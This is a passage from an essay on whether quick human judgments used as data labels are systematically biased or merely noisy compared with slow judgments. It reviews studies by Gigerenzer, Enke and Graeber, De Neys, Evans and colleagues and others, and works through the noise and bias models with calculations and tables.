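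This objection has some force against the Linda problem. Gigerenzer notes that listeners expect what a speaker tells them to be relevant, and Linda's biography is irrelevant if the question is only about the logic of "and". A cooperative reader might therefore take "likely" to mean something like "in keeping with the description". Kahneman and Tversky had already acknowledged this difficulty in *On the study of statistical intuitions* (1982), which lists conversational rules among the complications of research on intuition. If a reader would still understand the question this way after an hour's thought, her quick and slow answers agree and there is no item-level bias, even if both answers violate probability theory.

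Gigerenzer's main example of random error mistaken for bias is a study in which 39 students estimated how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. On average, they overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones, which the researchers interpreted as two biases. Gigerenzer attributes the pattern to regression toward the mean. When two quantities are imperfectly correlated, extreme values of one tend to go with less extreme values of the other. He notes that in a repeat of the study, predicting the true figures from the estimates, instead of the other way round, seemed to reverse the biases. For example, causes that people estimated at 10 to 100 deaths a year actually killed about 50 to 500.

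This is a good reason not to conclude that people exaggerate rare dangers because the news makes them memorable. But the original estimates still count against the noise view of labels. Each estimate in the original plot was an average over all 39 students, so if their errors had averaged to zero on every cause, the estimates would have been close to the true figures for rare and common causes alike. They were too high for rare causes, which is an item-level bias even if noise in people's minds produced it. The third view explains how that could happen. For a developer who has only the estimates, the practical lesson of the repeat study is to raise the low ones, not lower them.

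Gigerenzer's objection that researchers hand-pick their questions is harder to answer. Asked whether New York or Rome is further south, people tend to go by temperature, which is usually a good guide to latitude. But New York is both colder and further south. Gigerenzer calls this an intelligent inference, and Kahneman and Frederick could call it attribute substitution. These descriptions are compatible, so the important issue is how often such questions come up. Studies of general knowledge typically found that people's confidence was about 10 percentage points above their accuracy. An analysis of 130 studies found that this gap almost disappeared when researchers used representative questions instead of hand-picked ones.

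The same thing happened with a classic demonstration of availability. Tversky and Kahneman asked whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of a word. More people chose the first, supposedly because words are easier to recall by their first letter. But all five are unusual in being more common in third place. When Gigerenzer and his colleagues repeated the study with every consonant, people's judgments followed the true frequencies closely but were less extreme than them.

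The bat-and-ball problem withstands these objections best. It has only one right answer, and random error would not put about 94% of the wrong answers on a single number. The New York and Rome example still shows bias on one item, but not that people are poor judges of geography. The Linda problem is more doubtful, because the majority may be giving a considered answer to a slightly different question. A developer can't infer from any of these examples how many items in a dataset have a large bias. A set of fact-checked political claims may have more such items than most datasets, since fact-checkers have little reason to investigate claims that are obviously true or false.

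### What the heuristic-bias view predicts

If raters take shortcuts, their wrong answers to open questions should cluster on particular values instead of scattering around the slow answer. Datasets should also contain items on which nine out of ten quick raters disagree with the slow answer, which would be very rare if quick labels were only noisy. Adding raters on those items would only increase confidence in the wrong answer. However, raters who use different shortcuts may make different mistakes, so scattered answers wouldn't rule out shortcuts.

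This view predicts that raters will often be confident when they are wrong, because they have answered an easier question than the one they were asked and have little reason to feel unsure. The noise view predicts that they will tend to feel unsure when they are wrong.

An observer should also be able to predict the direction of the error from the item alone. Gigerenzer complains that researchers rarely define a heuristic precisely and instead use it to explain errors they have already found, which is nearly always possible. A fair test would name the shortcut in advance. For political claims, one group could rate how typical each claim sounds of the speaker's party, while a second group labels the claims quickly and a third labels them after researching them. If the quick labelers rely on typicality, their labels should be too high on false claims that sound typical and too low on true claims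 that don't. Rewriting an item so that the shortcut gives the right answer should also remove the error, as it does for the magazine and the banana.

Finally, if raters use extra time to abandon the shortcut, their answers should move in the same direction on items where it misleads. Experiments can test this directly by asking the same person for a fast answer and then a slower one.

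## The view that random noise in the mind produces systematic bias

The students who estimated American deaths from 41 causes guessed too high for rare causes and too low for common ones. A mental shortcut might explain this, but so might random error that enters while a person is still working out the answer.

Suppose a claim has no chance of being true, and half the raters form an impression that is 10 percentage points too high while the other half form one that is 10 points too low. The first group reports 10%, and the second reports 0% because a probability can't be negative. The average answer is 5%, even though the errors in the raters' impressions average to zero.

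Let x be the impression a rater would form without noise, ε a random error that averages to zero, and f the way she turns an impression into an answer. If she makes the error while moving a slider, her label is f(x) + ε, and averaging over raters removes ε. If the error is in her impression, her label is f(x + ε), and its average can differ from f(x) whenever f is not a straight line. *Noise in Cognition* (2025) argues that most of the randomness in people's judgments may arise at this earlier stage, with the senses and the final response adding little.

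### Misread memories

In 2014 the researchers Costello and Watts proposed that people estimate a probability by recalling past cases and counting them, but misread some of the cases. *The Bayesian Sampler* describes the initial version of this model, which it calls "probability theory plus noise". Each time a person recalls a case, there is a fixed chance d that they mistake a success for a failure or a failure for a success. If the true share of successes is p, the average estimate is

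(1 − d)p + d(1 − p) = (1 − 2d)p + d

If each remembered case has a 10% chance of being misread (d = 0.1), a true share of 5% becomes an average estimate of 14%. Out of 100 remembered cases, 5 are successes and 95 are failures. On average, a person misreads 0.5 successes as failures and 9.5 failures as successes, and so counts 4.5 + 9.5 = 14 successes. The estimate is too high because there are far more failures than successes to misread. For the same reason, a true share of 95% becomes 86%, while 50% stays at 50%.

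The bias cancels out in some combinations of estimates. For example, the average estimates of an event and its opposite still add up to 100%, because one is too high by as much as the other is too low. A researcher who checked only this sum would conclude that people were reasoning correctly.

The model is less successful with Linda. In the earlier example, she had a 5% chance of being a bank teller and a 4.5% chance of being a feminist bank teller. With d = 0.1, the average estimates are 14% and 13.6%. These are close enough for random scatter to often reverse their order, but if people make the two estimates independently, this will happen less than half the time. Yet most people choose the wrong order. If people misread the longer description more often, with d = 0.2, its average estimate would rise to 22.7% and the wrong order would become the more common one. But the initial model uses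 the same d for everything, so it doesn't predict this.

Recalling more cases makes an estimate less variable but doesn't bring its average closer to p. Whether the 14% counts as item-level bias therefore depends on how people reach their slow judgment. If they look up the records and find 5%, the quick label is 9 points too high on average. If they only search their memories for longer, the slow judgment also averages 14%, and the quick label is an unbiased estimate of it.

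### Shrinking towards a default

*The Bayesian Sampler* argues for another explanation, in which people reason sensibly from a small number of remembered cases. One example is a coconut shy, a fairground stall where people throw balls at coconuts. Someone who remembers three throws, all misses, shouldn't conclude that hitting a coconut is impossible. If she started by treating every success rate as equally likely, Bayes' rule would give her next throw a (0 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 20% chance of success. This is the same as averaging the 0% success rate she remembers with a default answer of 50%, giving them weights of 60% and 40%.

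Let λ be the weight on the person's own noisy impression, and m the default, the answer they would give before thinking about the question at all. If the impression is right on average, with a mean of x, the average answer is

λx + (1 − λ)m

When x is also the slow judgment, the bias on each item is (1 − λ)(m − x). Answers are too high when x is below the default, m, and too low when x is above it. The bias grows as people trust their own impression less.

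Shrinking an answer in this way reduces a single rater's typical error. Suppose the correct answers to a set of questions vary around the default with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and a rater's impressions vary around the correct answers with the same standard deviation. The best weight is then λ = 20²/(20² + 20²) = 0.5, which reduces her root-mean-square error from 20 points to about 14.

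But shrinking makes a crowd's average less accurate. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 20 points above the default, and 100 such raters answer it. If they all reported their raw impressions, their average would typically miss by about 2 points. If they all shrank their answers, their average would vary by only about 1 point, but around a value 10 points too low. A developer who hired 10,000 raters would reduce that variation further, but the average would still be about 10 points too low.

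The damage to a trained model depends on where the default comes from. Shrinking towards the average slow judgment for each kind of item that the model can tell apart does little harm, as with the well-calibrated raters described earlier. But if raters shrink towards 50% on a kind of claim that is nearly always true, the model will learn to underrate those claims.

### Measuring people's doubt

*Cognitive Uncertainty* (Enke and Graeber, 2023) tested this account in online experiments with more than 3,000 people. In one task, a computer chose between two bags of red and blue balls, A and B, and drew one or more balls from the chosen bag. Participants knew how many balls of each color were in each bag and how likely the computer was to choose each bag, and gave the probability that it had chosen A. For example, if the computer chooses A 90% of the time, and 75 of the 100 balls in A are red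 but only 25 of the 100 in B are, then drawing one red ball makes A about 96% likely.

In a second task, participants saw lottery tickets, such as a 25% chance of $20, and said what guaranteed payment would be worth as much to them. After each answer, they said how sure they were that it was within a narrow range of the best one. Enke and Graeber call the remaining doubt cognitive uncertainty, so someone who is 70% sure has a cognitive uncertainty of 30%. Participants reported some doubt in 93% of their answers on the bags and 83% on the lotteries.

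If people's answers tracked the correct probabilities exactly, they would rise one point for every point the correct probability rises. The table shows how much they rose on average, according to Enke and Graeber's statistical fits. For the lotteries, answers are shown as percentages of the prize.

| Task | Participants report no doubt | Participants report 50% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Which bag did the computer choose? | 0.71 points | 0.50 points |
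| How much is this lottery worth? | 0.73 points | 0.40 points |

When bag A is 96% likely, the fit gives an average answer of about 88% from people with no doubt and 74% from people with 50% doubt. When A is 4% likely, it gives 22% and 28%. So the doubtful participants gave answers that were too low when the right answer was high, and too high when it was low. Doubt doesn't explain all of the error, since even people who reported none had average answers that were too close to 50%. But among participants with below-median doubt, the median answer was close to the correct one.

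Reported doubt seems to reflect, at least partly, randomness in people's thinking. When the same problem came up twice, participants who had reported more doubt changed their answers more, with correlations of 0.27 for lotteries and 0.30 for bags. To test whether doubt causes the bias or only accompanies it, Enke and Graeber made some problems harder at random. A participant might see "(7 × 6/2 − 11)%" instead of "10%". Doubt rose by 45% on lotteries and 48% on bags, and the answers moved further towards the middle.

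This is good evidence that difficulty causes the bias, but it doesn't show whether people are shrinking a noisy impression. Someone unwilling to do the arithmetic might just pick a number. Enke and Graeber point out that if people think the problem through with probability λ and otherwise answer at random around m, the average answer is again λx + (1 − λ)m. A developer may need a different remedy in each case. Suppose the correct answer is 95%, λ is 0.6 and m is 50%, so the average is 77% under both explanations. The median label is 95% if 60% of raters answer 95% and the rest guess lower numbers, but about 77% if every rater shrinks her answer.

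The weakest part of the theory is the default. Enke and Graeber estimated it at 52% for the bags and between 40% and 43% for the lotteries, but they have no general theory of where it comes from. The bags problems were symmetric around 50%, so participants could have learned that 50% was a typical answer, or they could have used it to mean "I don't know". In further experiments, Enke and Graeber increased the number of possible outcomes from two to ten, which should have lowered the default if people divide probability equally among the options, but the results were mixed. Without an independent way to find the default, a researcher could choose one after seeing the answers to fit almost any error.

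The experiments also measure error against Bayes' rule or expected value, not against what the participants would conclude after long thought. A participant with more time and a textbook might well reach the correct answer about the bags, but a considered answer about the lotteries could still differ from expected value because the person dislikes risk. The results also don't show that time alone removes doubt, since participants who spent longer on the whole study reported about as much doubt as those who finished sooner.

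*Behavioral Signatures of Cognitive Noise*, a review by Oprea and Woodford (2026), extends the argument from these tasks to many of the best-known biases in economics. They propose that people represent information imprecisely because their mental resources are limited, and that many biases may be the best response to this imprecision. They add that people use these resources where they seem most useful, so the amount of bias can depend on features of the situation that ought to be irrelevant, including a person's recent experience. If this is true of raters, the same claim could get a different average label in a batch of easy claims than in a batch of hard ones, and a developer who measured the bias on one batch couldn't assume it would be the same on the next.

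### Leaning before the evidence arrives

A rater may also lean towards an answer before she considers the item at all, perhaps because most of the claims she has just labeled were false. In the deadline model described earlier, her belief X was a running total of evidence that started at zero. Let it start at x0 instead. At time t, its mean is x0 + μt and its variance is still 2Dt, so the chance that she gives the answer the evidence supports is

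Φ((x0 + μt)/√(2Dt))

With μ = D = 1 and x0 = −0.5, she initially gives that answer a probability of about 38%.

| Deadline t | Correct answers with no initial lean | Correct answers with x0 = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 50% |
| 2 | 84% | 77% |

At the shortest deadline, most raters give the wrong answer, although the evidence contains no bias. A majority vote of 11 raters is right less than 1% of the time, compared with 73% when nobody has a lean. At t = 0.5, the evidence has on average exactly cancelled the lean. Cancelling it takes a time of −x0/μ, so the lean lasts longest on items with weak evidence. If μ were 0.1 instead of 1, it would last until t = 5.

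Noise doesn't cause this lean, but it does reduce the lean's effect on answers over time. Suppose there is no useful evidence, so μ = 0. A rater who starts at −0.5 gives the answer she leans against 13% of the time at t = 0.1, 31% at t = 0.5 and 40% at t = 2. Her starting point still shifts her belief by the same amount, but the accumulated noise has grown, so the shift has less effect on her answer. Some of the improvement with time is therefore just noise replacing bias.

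Linn and colleagues model people who stop as soon as they feel sure, rather than at a deadline. Each person decides when X reaches θ or −θ. In one simulation with μ = D = θ = 1, half of 10,000 people started at zero and half at −0.5. The first person to decide, at about t = 0.01, followed an initial lean and was wrong, while the last, at about t = 10, was right.

The first decision almost always comes from someone who starts close to a threshold, because they need only a small change to cross it. In this example, the chance that it comes from someone without a lean falls roughly as 1/N³ as the group size N grows. A group of about 100 can be enough for the person with the strongest lean to decide first nearly every time, if people's leans differ clearly and the evidence isn't too strong.

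The last people to decide have been jolted between the thresholds for so long that their starting point no longer affects which one they reach. They are right exactly as often as if they had started without a lean, which is only 73% of the time with the numbers above, because deciding slowly doesn't improve their evidence.

These results assume that people decide independently and choose when to stop, but a developer is more likely to set a time limit. In *Hitting Probabilities for Fast Stochastic Search*, Linn and Lawley (2024) find that nearly all people who reach a threshold before a short limit reach the one nearer their starting point, whichever way the evidence points. Suppose X starts 0.4 from one threshold and 0.6 from the other, with D = 1 and no evidence either way. Without a limit, it reaches the farther threshold first 40% of the time. If the limit is random and averages 0.01,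 only about 12% of the decisions made in time are at the farther threshold.

### Fast and slow answers about tilted stripes

Dekel and Sagi (2020), in *Perceptual bias is reduced with longer reaction times during visual discrimination*, looked for this pattern in simple visual judgments. Seven people saw a striped patch for a twentieth of a second and said whether it tilted clockwise or anticlockwise. The tilt was only half a degree, and they answered correctly about 70% of the time. The patch tilted clockwise on 75% of trials in some blocks and 25% in others. People learned to expect the more common tilt and reported it more often, whichever way the patch actually tilted.

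Dekel and Sagi then divided each person's answers into a faster and a slower half. Going from the 25% blocks to the 75% blocks raised the rate of "clockwise" answers to the same patch by more than 30 percentage points among the faster answers, but made almost no difference among the slower ones. In an online repeat of the experiment, the bias also fell as response time increased for 48 of 50 people.

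However, the slower answers were no better at distinguishing the two tilts. The patch had already vanished, so people who took longer got no new evidence, whereas someone who spends an hour reading state budgets does.

The bias from optical illusions faded more slowly than the bias from expectations as people took longer to answer. When tilted stripes surround a vertical patch, the patch appears to tilt the other way. This bias was about half as large in answers that took two seconds as in answers that took roughly half a second. A shifted starting point in the standard threshold model would have made it fade much faster. Dekel and Sagi could explain the slower decline either by adding a bias in the evidence or by assuming that people's stopping times didn't depend on how sure they were.

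Dekel and Sagi show that a single noisy process also produces the pattern in the first experiment, which many psychologists would take as a sign of two systems, one fast and biased, the other slow and accurate. So a bias found only in quick raters doesn't show that they used a different kind of thinking from slow raters.

Dekel and Sagi's participants chose how long to take, so the results are limited evidence of how time affects bias. In the model, when random noise happens to push a person towards their initial lean, they answer quickly and in line with it. Fast answers can therefore be more biased even if forcing people to wait would change little. Dekel and Sagi warn that comparing fast and slow answers is not the same as changing how long people take.

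### When more time makes it worse

A bias in the drift has a different effect from an initial lean. A rater might give too much weight to evidence on one side each time she considers it. Suppose the evidence should move her belief towards the correct answer at a rate of 1, but her bias pushes the other way at a rate of 1.5. Her belief then drifts towards the wrong answer at a rate of 0.5. With D = 1 and no initial lean, her chance of being right falls as she thinks longer, from 46% at t = 0.1 to 40% at t = 0.5 and 31% at t = 2.

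A labeler's slow judgment may come from more of the same thinking that produced her quick label. In that case the slow judgment will be wrong too, and the quick label is a noisy but unbiased estimate of it. If the slow judgment instead comes from research or discussion that corrects how she weighs the evidence, the quick label is biased, and giving her a few more minutes without that help will make the label worse.

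Drift biases can arise by chance. In *Idiosyncratic choice bias in decision tasks naturally emerges from neuronal network dynamics*, Lebovich, Darshan and colleagues (2018) showed 100 people a vertical line with another line crossing it and asked whether the lines crossed above or below its middle. In the 20 trials where they crossed exactly in the middle, 24% of people chose "up" significantly more often than chance would predict, and another 24% did the same with "down". Across the group, 50.5% of answers to these trials were "up", so the individual biases cancelled out almost exactly.

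Lebovich and colleagues explain this with a model of two competing groups of neurons, one for each answer. Some neurons fire faster than others, so by chance one group will be slightly more active. This imbalance stays the same from trial to trial, while the timing of the firing varies. A person who waits for more evidence averages out the variation in timing but not the imbalance, so in the model longer deliberation makes personal biases stronger. Adding neurons doesn't remove the bias, because it shrinks both the imbalance and the random variation that would otherwise hide it.

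For a developer, this kind of bias resembles Ana's habit of giving high ratings, which became noise once the crowd included Ben.

### Noise in the mind, bias in the label

Quick labels can therefore come from noisy thinking and still be systematically biased. The noise view is wrong to equate randomness in a rater's thinking with randomness in her label. Averaging removes only the randomness in the labels, not a bias created by random errors in people's thinking. Evidence that people answer the same question differently on different days is therefore not enough to show that their average answer will be right.

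A predictable error doesn't by itself show that people took a shortcut. People could overestimate how common rare causes of death are because news reports make them memorable, because they misread their memories, or because they are unsure and shift their estimates towards a middling number.

Noise alone has trouble with the bat and the ball, though. Shrinking a noisy impression would spread people's answers over a range of prices, whereas nearly all the wrong answers were exactly 10 cents. People may well do both. *Noise and Bias* describes a model in which they combine imprecise calculation with simpler shortcuts, and Enke and Graeber speculate that a strong intuition could serve as the default. The average quick label would then be

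λx + (1 − λ)g(A(q))

where g(A(q)) is the answer that the shortcut gives on question q. If λ is 0, this is the heuristic-bias view in its pure form. If λ is 1, the average label equals x, as on the noise view. In between, a rater who half trusts her impression of Republican governors and half remembers a news story about the Massachusetts budget will give an answer somewhere between the two.

Raters' confidence can help separate these possibilities. If raters' answers shrink towards a default because they feel unsure, the largest biases should come with the most doubt. The heuristic-bias view instead predicts confident mistakes. In Enke and Graeber's data, people who reported more doubt did tend to be further from the correct answer, but the correlations were only 0.31 for lotteries and 0.17 for bags. A developer who discarded every doubtful label would therefore still keep many large errors.

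## Do people shift in a consistent direction when given more time?

The most direct way to compare quick and slow answers is to collect both from the same people and look at the change. In a two-response design, people answer first under time pressure and then again without it. If quick answers are merely noisy, the second answers should spread out from 50% in both directions. If people start with a shortcut or a leaning and then drop it, their answers to an item should shift in the same direction.

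### Rough estimates and political claims

Evans and colleagues collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people on two tasks, both answered with a probability. In Fermi comparisons, people judged whether one quantity was smaller than another (for example, whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg) and could not look anything up. In the other task, they judged whether a political claim was true and could search the web.

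People had 15 seconds to answer a Fermi comparison, then 60 more seconds to revise their answer, then another 180. For political claims, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. Even the slow judgments were therefore quick compared with hours of fact-checking. They took at most about four minutes for Fermi comparisons and eight for political claims, and often less because people could stop early.

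Many first answers were exactly 50%. With more time, people became more confident, some that the statement was true and others that it was false. Those who were confident from the start were less likely to change their answers. Slow answers were more accurate on average, but by less than Evans and colleagues had hoped.

This pattern could come from noise or from systematic bias that differs between claims. If quick labels were too high on some claims and too low on others, as in the invented table of four raters, a plot of answers pooled over many questions would show movement in both directions, even if every rater moved the same way on each claim.

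Evans and colleagues also measured people's error against the truth on single questions. Always answering 50% gives a squared error of 0.25, so people who average more than that on a question would have done better to answer 50%. Some questions in both tasks had errors above 0.25, and they call these counter-intuitive. Errors this large can occur when a crowd is confidently split as well as when it is confidently wrong. If 60% of people put 95% on the right answer and the other 40% put 95% on the wrong one, the average squared error is 0.36, although the majority is right. Confidently wrong crowds were probably uncommon in this dataset, since people's slow judgments of true statements generally fell between 60% and 100%.

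### More often right, but with larger errors

Evans reports in his slides that, before building the main dataset, the team ran a pilot with different people and time limits. It used 500 questions for each task, half of them true, and 250 Mechanical Turk workers per task, who earned bonuses for low squared error. They had 5 seconds to answer each Fermi comparison and could then revise their answer before later deadlines at 20, 80 and 320 seconds. For political claims, the deadlines were 20, 60, 180 and 540 seconds.

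| Pilot task | Quickest answers correct | Slowest answers correct | Squared error with more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi comparisons | 59% | 79% | Tended to fall |
| Political claims | 56% | 65% | Tended to rise |

People judging political claims were right more often but had larger errors because their confidence grew faster than their accuracy. For example, if a group is right 56% of the time and always puts 60% on its chosen answer, its squared error is 0.56 × 0.4² + 0.44 × 0.6², or about 0.25. If the group later becomes right 65% of the time but puts 95% on its answer, its squared error rises to 0.65 × 0.05² + 0.35 × 0.95², or about 0.32. If it had instead put 65% on its answer, matching its accuracy, its squared error would have fallen to about 0.23.

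Ideal reasoners wouldn't have this problem, because on average more evidence can only reduce their squared error. So the pilot is evidence against the simplest version of the noise view, in which people start out well calibrated and stay that way. But it doesn't show that the quick answers were biased as predictions of the slow ones, because the overconfidence is in the slow answers, which the quick answers are meant to predict.

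Reversals were uncommon. On political claims, the chance that a person crossed from one side of 50% to the other was 12% in the second period, 11% in the third and 5% in the fourth. The figures for Fermi comparisons were 13%, 13% and 6%. Much of the movement was from exactly 50% to an extreme, which doesn't count as crossing. On Fermi comparisons, people said 50% most of the time at first and 0% or 100% most of the time by the end.

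The rise in accuracy means that people moved towards the truth more often than away from it. But the noise view also predicts this, so the rise doesn't help us choose between the noise view and the bias view.

### Predicting the slow answers

Evans and colleagues then tested how well algorithms could predict slow judgments in the main dataset. In one condition, the algorithms could train on all the slow judgments outside the test set. In the harshest condition, they had no access to the slow judgment for 97% of person-question pairs. This resembles the situation of a developer who buys mostly quick labels. The table gives the predictions' mean squared error, so lower is better.

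| Prediction | Political claims, all slow labels | Political claims, 3% of slow labels | Fermi, all slow labels | Fermi, 3% of slow labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Regression on everyone's answers to the question | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.114 |
| Neural network that learns about users and questions | 0.130 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| Average slow answer, given the truth | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
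| The truth, with full confidence | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.216 | 0.216 |

Hiding nearly all the slow judgments of political claims raised the regression's error only from 0.123 to 0.127. This is weak evidence that quick labels can replace slow ones, because even with every slow label the regression was only 10% better than always guessing 50%. Slow labels did make a difference on Fermi comparisons, where the regression was 29% better than that baseline with all of them and 17% better with few of them.

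The table is also weaker evidence than it seems about whether a person's quick answer predicts their slow one, because the algorithms mostly had to work from other people's answers. To keep training and test data apart, Evans and colleagues removed the person's medium judgment for every test item and the quick judgment for 80% of them.

We can get something else out of the bottom row. A model that predicts the truth with full confidence misses each slow judgment by exactly as much as that judgment misses the truth. The slow judgments of political claims therefore had a squared error of 0.242 against the fact-checkers' verdicts, hardly better than the 0.25 that people would have got by always saying 50%. If y is the probability a person puts on the right answer, then

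(1 − y)² = 0.25 − (y − 0.5) + (y − 0.5)²

The left side averages 0.242, and the last term, the error of always predicting 50%, averages 0.137. So y averages about 0.645, which means that after up to eight minutes with a search engine, people put about 64.5% on the right answer on average. The same calculation gives about 67% for Fermi comparisons.

On Fermi comparisons, the regression on people's answers (0.098) also did better than a model that was given the correct answer and predicted the average response to it (0.111). People's responses to each question evidently had something in common beyond a tendency toward the correct answer. People might have made the same mistakes or just agreed on which questions were easy, and we can't tell which from the table.

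Evans and colleagues attribute the weak results to the dataset. Quick and slow answers were too similar, so they recommend tasks that need more thinking and research, where each extra bit of work improves the answer a little. They also couldn't separate differences in users' skill from noise, and the best two-thirds of users may not have differed in skill at all. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the algorithms couldn't learn to predict from a question's wording whether people would find it hard. They suggest collecting millions of questions with mostly quick labels, but say it is unclear how well this would work.

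Judgments that change little between 30 seconds and eight minutes may still change a lot by five hours. In the pilot, Evans compared two ways of dividing a fixed budget, with either 9.8 or 2.3 quick judgments for each slower one, and concluded that time for research and calculation helps the models.

### First answers to trick questions

Psychologists have used the two-response design mostly on problems with a tempting wrong answer. *Fast logic?* (Bago and De Neys, 2017) reports four experiments with about 420 people. In one type of problem, people were told that a study included 995 engineers and 5 boxers, and that one person in it was "strong". They then chose which group the person more likely belonged to. The stereotype suggests a boxer, but engineers outnumber boxers by 199 to 1, which should outweigh one mildly telling word. In the other type, people judged whether a conclusion followed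 from two premises when logic and common knowledge pointed to different answers. For example, "Roses are flowers" is true but doesn't follow from the premises that all flowers need water and that roses need water.

In the first experiment, people were only told to give the first answer that came to mind. In the second, they had 3 seconds, roughly the time that other people had needed just to read the problem and click. In the third, they had to hold a pattern of dots in memory while they answered, which left less attention for the problem. The fourth combined the dots with the deadline. Afterwards everyone saw the problem again and could take as long as they liked. The table shows the averages over the four experiments.

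| First answer, then final answer | Engineers and boxers | Logic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Right, then right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong, then right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right, then wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

Most correct final answers were already correct the first time: 74.8% of those about the groups and 87.6% of those on the logic problems. If people needed to deliberate to escape the tempting answer, we would expect most correct final answers to come from people who were wrong at first. Neither the deadline nor the dots made correct first answers rarer.

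For labels, it is more useful to compare the share of answers that were right at first and at the end. On the group problems, that share rose from 33% to 40%. Random guessing would have been right half the time, so neither guessing nor scatter around the right answer can explain the first answers. People leaned towards the stereotype, and when they changed their minds, they moved away from it about three times as often as towards it. The shift therefore had a common direction, but it was only 7 percentage points, and about 2 on the logic problems.

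The majority here gives the stereotyped answer both quickly and with more time. A developer could therefore use the quick labels to predict the slow judgments quite well, even though most labels of either kind would be wrong.

The experiments have a selection problem. Bago and De Neys discarded every trial on which a person missed the deadline or forgot the dots, about 17% of trials in the fourth experiment. If slower or weaker reasoners failed more often, the remaining trials would overstate how good people's first answers are.

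### How much does deliberation add?

De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, uses results like these to argue against what he calls exclusivity, the assumption that only deliberation can produce certain answers. He reports the same pattern in moral dilemmas and in choices between selfishness and sharing, where the answer that theorists had attributed to deliberation was usually present from the start. *The Smart System 1* (2019) reports similar evidence from seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem.

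De Neys also cites studies that compare people whose thinking is restricted with people who are free to deliberate. In one of the largest studies of reasoning bias, by Lawson, Larrick and Soll, restrictions lowered accuracy from 62% to 52% across a wide range of classic problems. A ten-point loss matters to anyone buying labels, but hurried people still gave most of the right answers that unhurried people did.

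He accepts that deliberation sometimes corrects a first answer, but claims this is rare. He also concedes that no experiment can rule out some deliberation in the first few seconds, because the theory doesn't specify how long intuition takes. That would be a serious problem for a theory of the mind, but it hardly affects a developer, who pays for three seconds of a rater's time whether or not the rater deliberates.

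The critics' main objection is more relevant to labels. Bialek (2023), replying to De Neys, compares fast correct answers to true conclusions drawn from false premises. A superficial heuristic may happen to give the logical answer, but nothing guarantees it will do so again. *Are logical intuitions only make believe* describes the traditional version of this idea, in which fast processes can be right for the wrong reasons. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* weighs intuitive logic against simpler matching shortcuts.

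Someone who answers "engineer" because 995 is the biggest number on the screen gets the right answer, but the same shortcut can fail on another problem. Suppose that person can win a prize by drawing a red marble from one of two trays. The small tray has 1 red marble among 10 and the large one has 9 among 100. Many people go for the nine red marbles even though the small tray offers the better chance, which De Neys gives as a standard example of bias. So if the critics are right, good quick labels on one set of items don't show that quick labels will be good on a set where the surface cues point to the wrong answer. Testing whether people rely on the shortcut requires items on which it and the logic give different answers, because pooled accuracy can't distinguish the two.

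The speed and confidence of a first answer also give some indication of its reliability. De Neys reviews studies in which people who gave the tempting answer were slower and less confident than on similar problems without a trap, although a few studies found no such difference. *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) extends this to questions that contain a wrong name, such as how many of each animal Moses took on the ark. Most people say two, overlooking that the ark was Noah's. People who missed the wrong name were less confident even when they had little chance to deliberate, which counts against the heuristic-bias view that people make these mistakes confidently. However, the accuracy of first answers tended to depend on how closely the wrong name was related to the right one, so someone who hadn't seen any answers could use that relation to predict where the errors will be.

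Who answers may also matter more than how long they take. Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys found in *The smart intuitor* that people's cognitive capacity correlated at 0.44 with giving a correct first answer, but at only 0.22 with correcting a wrong one. On problems of this kind, a developer might get better labels by selecting raters for cognitive capacity than by giving them more time.

### Second thoughts about headlines

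News headlines are closer to what raters label in practice. In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) showed people headlines from social media and asked whether each accurately described something that had happened. The main experiment had 1,012 participants, who each saw 16 political headlines. Half were true and half false, with equal numbers favouring Republicans and Democrats. One group answered within 7 seconds while remembering a pattern of five dots, then answered again with no time limit. A second group answered only once and could take as long as they wanted.

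With more time, people believed fewer of the false headlines but about as many of the true ones. In the statistical model, the log odds of believing a false headline were 0.38 lower for the second answer than for the first, compared with a drop of about 0.02 for true headlines. If 30% of people believed a false headline at first, about 23% would still believe it in their second answer. A separate test with 623 people and politically neutral headlines gave a similar result.

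The noise view can explain why belief in false headlines fell, even if belief in true headlines did not rise by as much. Suppose unhurried readers believe 60% of true headlines and 25% of false ones, and hurried readers guess at random on one headline in five. Hurried readers would then believe 58% of true headlines and 30% of false ones. The rate for true headlines barely changes because it was already close to the 50% expected from guessing.

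A lean towards believing things could have the same effect. In the deadline model with μ = D = 1, a reader who starts with no lean believes 31% of false headlines at t = 0.5 and 16% at t = 2, while belief in true headlines rises by the same amount, from 69% to 84%. If the reader starts half a unit towards "true", belief in false headlines falls from 50% to 23%, but belief in true ones rises only from 84% to 89%. Extra time weakens the effect of the lean and adds evidence, and for true headlines these two changes nearly cancel out.

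The difference between these explanations matters to a developer. Guessing can pull the average towards 50% but never past it, so most hurried readers would still reject any headline that most unhurried readers reject. But a strong enough lean towards belief could make most hurried readers believe such a headline. The averages that Bago and colleagues report don't distinguish the two explanations, but the answers to individual headlines could.

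The study was designed to answer a different question, whether people use deliberation to defend their politics. If they do, extra time should have made them more willing to believe headlines that suited their party and less willing to believe the rest. Instead, people favored headlines that suited their party by the same amount in their quick and slow answers. This partisan lean is therefore not an error in the quick label when measured against the slow judgment.

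### People stick to their first answer

In all of these studies the same person answers twice, and the first answer may affect the second. People may want to appear consistent, or may not bother to rethink a question they have already settled. Sticking with the first answer was especially easy in the Ought project, because people revised their earlier probability instead of giving a fresh one. If they did nothing, their quick answer became their slow one. This may partly explain why the quick and slow answers were so similar.

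Suppose the final answer is a mixture, with weight a on the person's first answer and 1 − a on the answer they would have given if nobody had asked before. The shift that the experiment records is then

(1 − a) × (slow answer without anchoring − quick answer)

If a is 0.3, a true shift of 20 points is measured as 14 points. This anchoring makes the bias of quick labels look smaller than it is but can't reverse its direction. Asking a second time could also make the bias look larger, if people take the request as a hint that their first answer was wrong.

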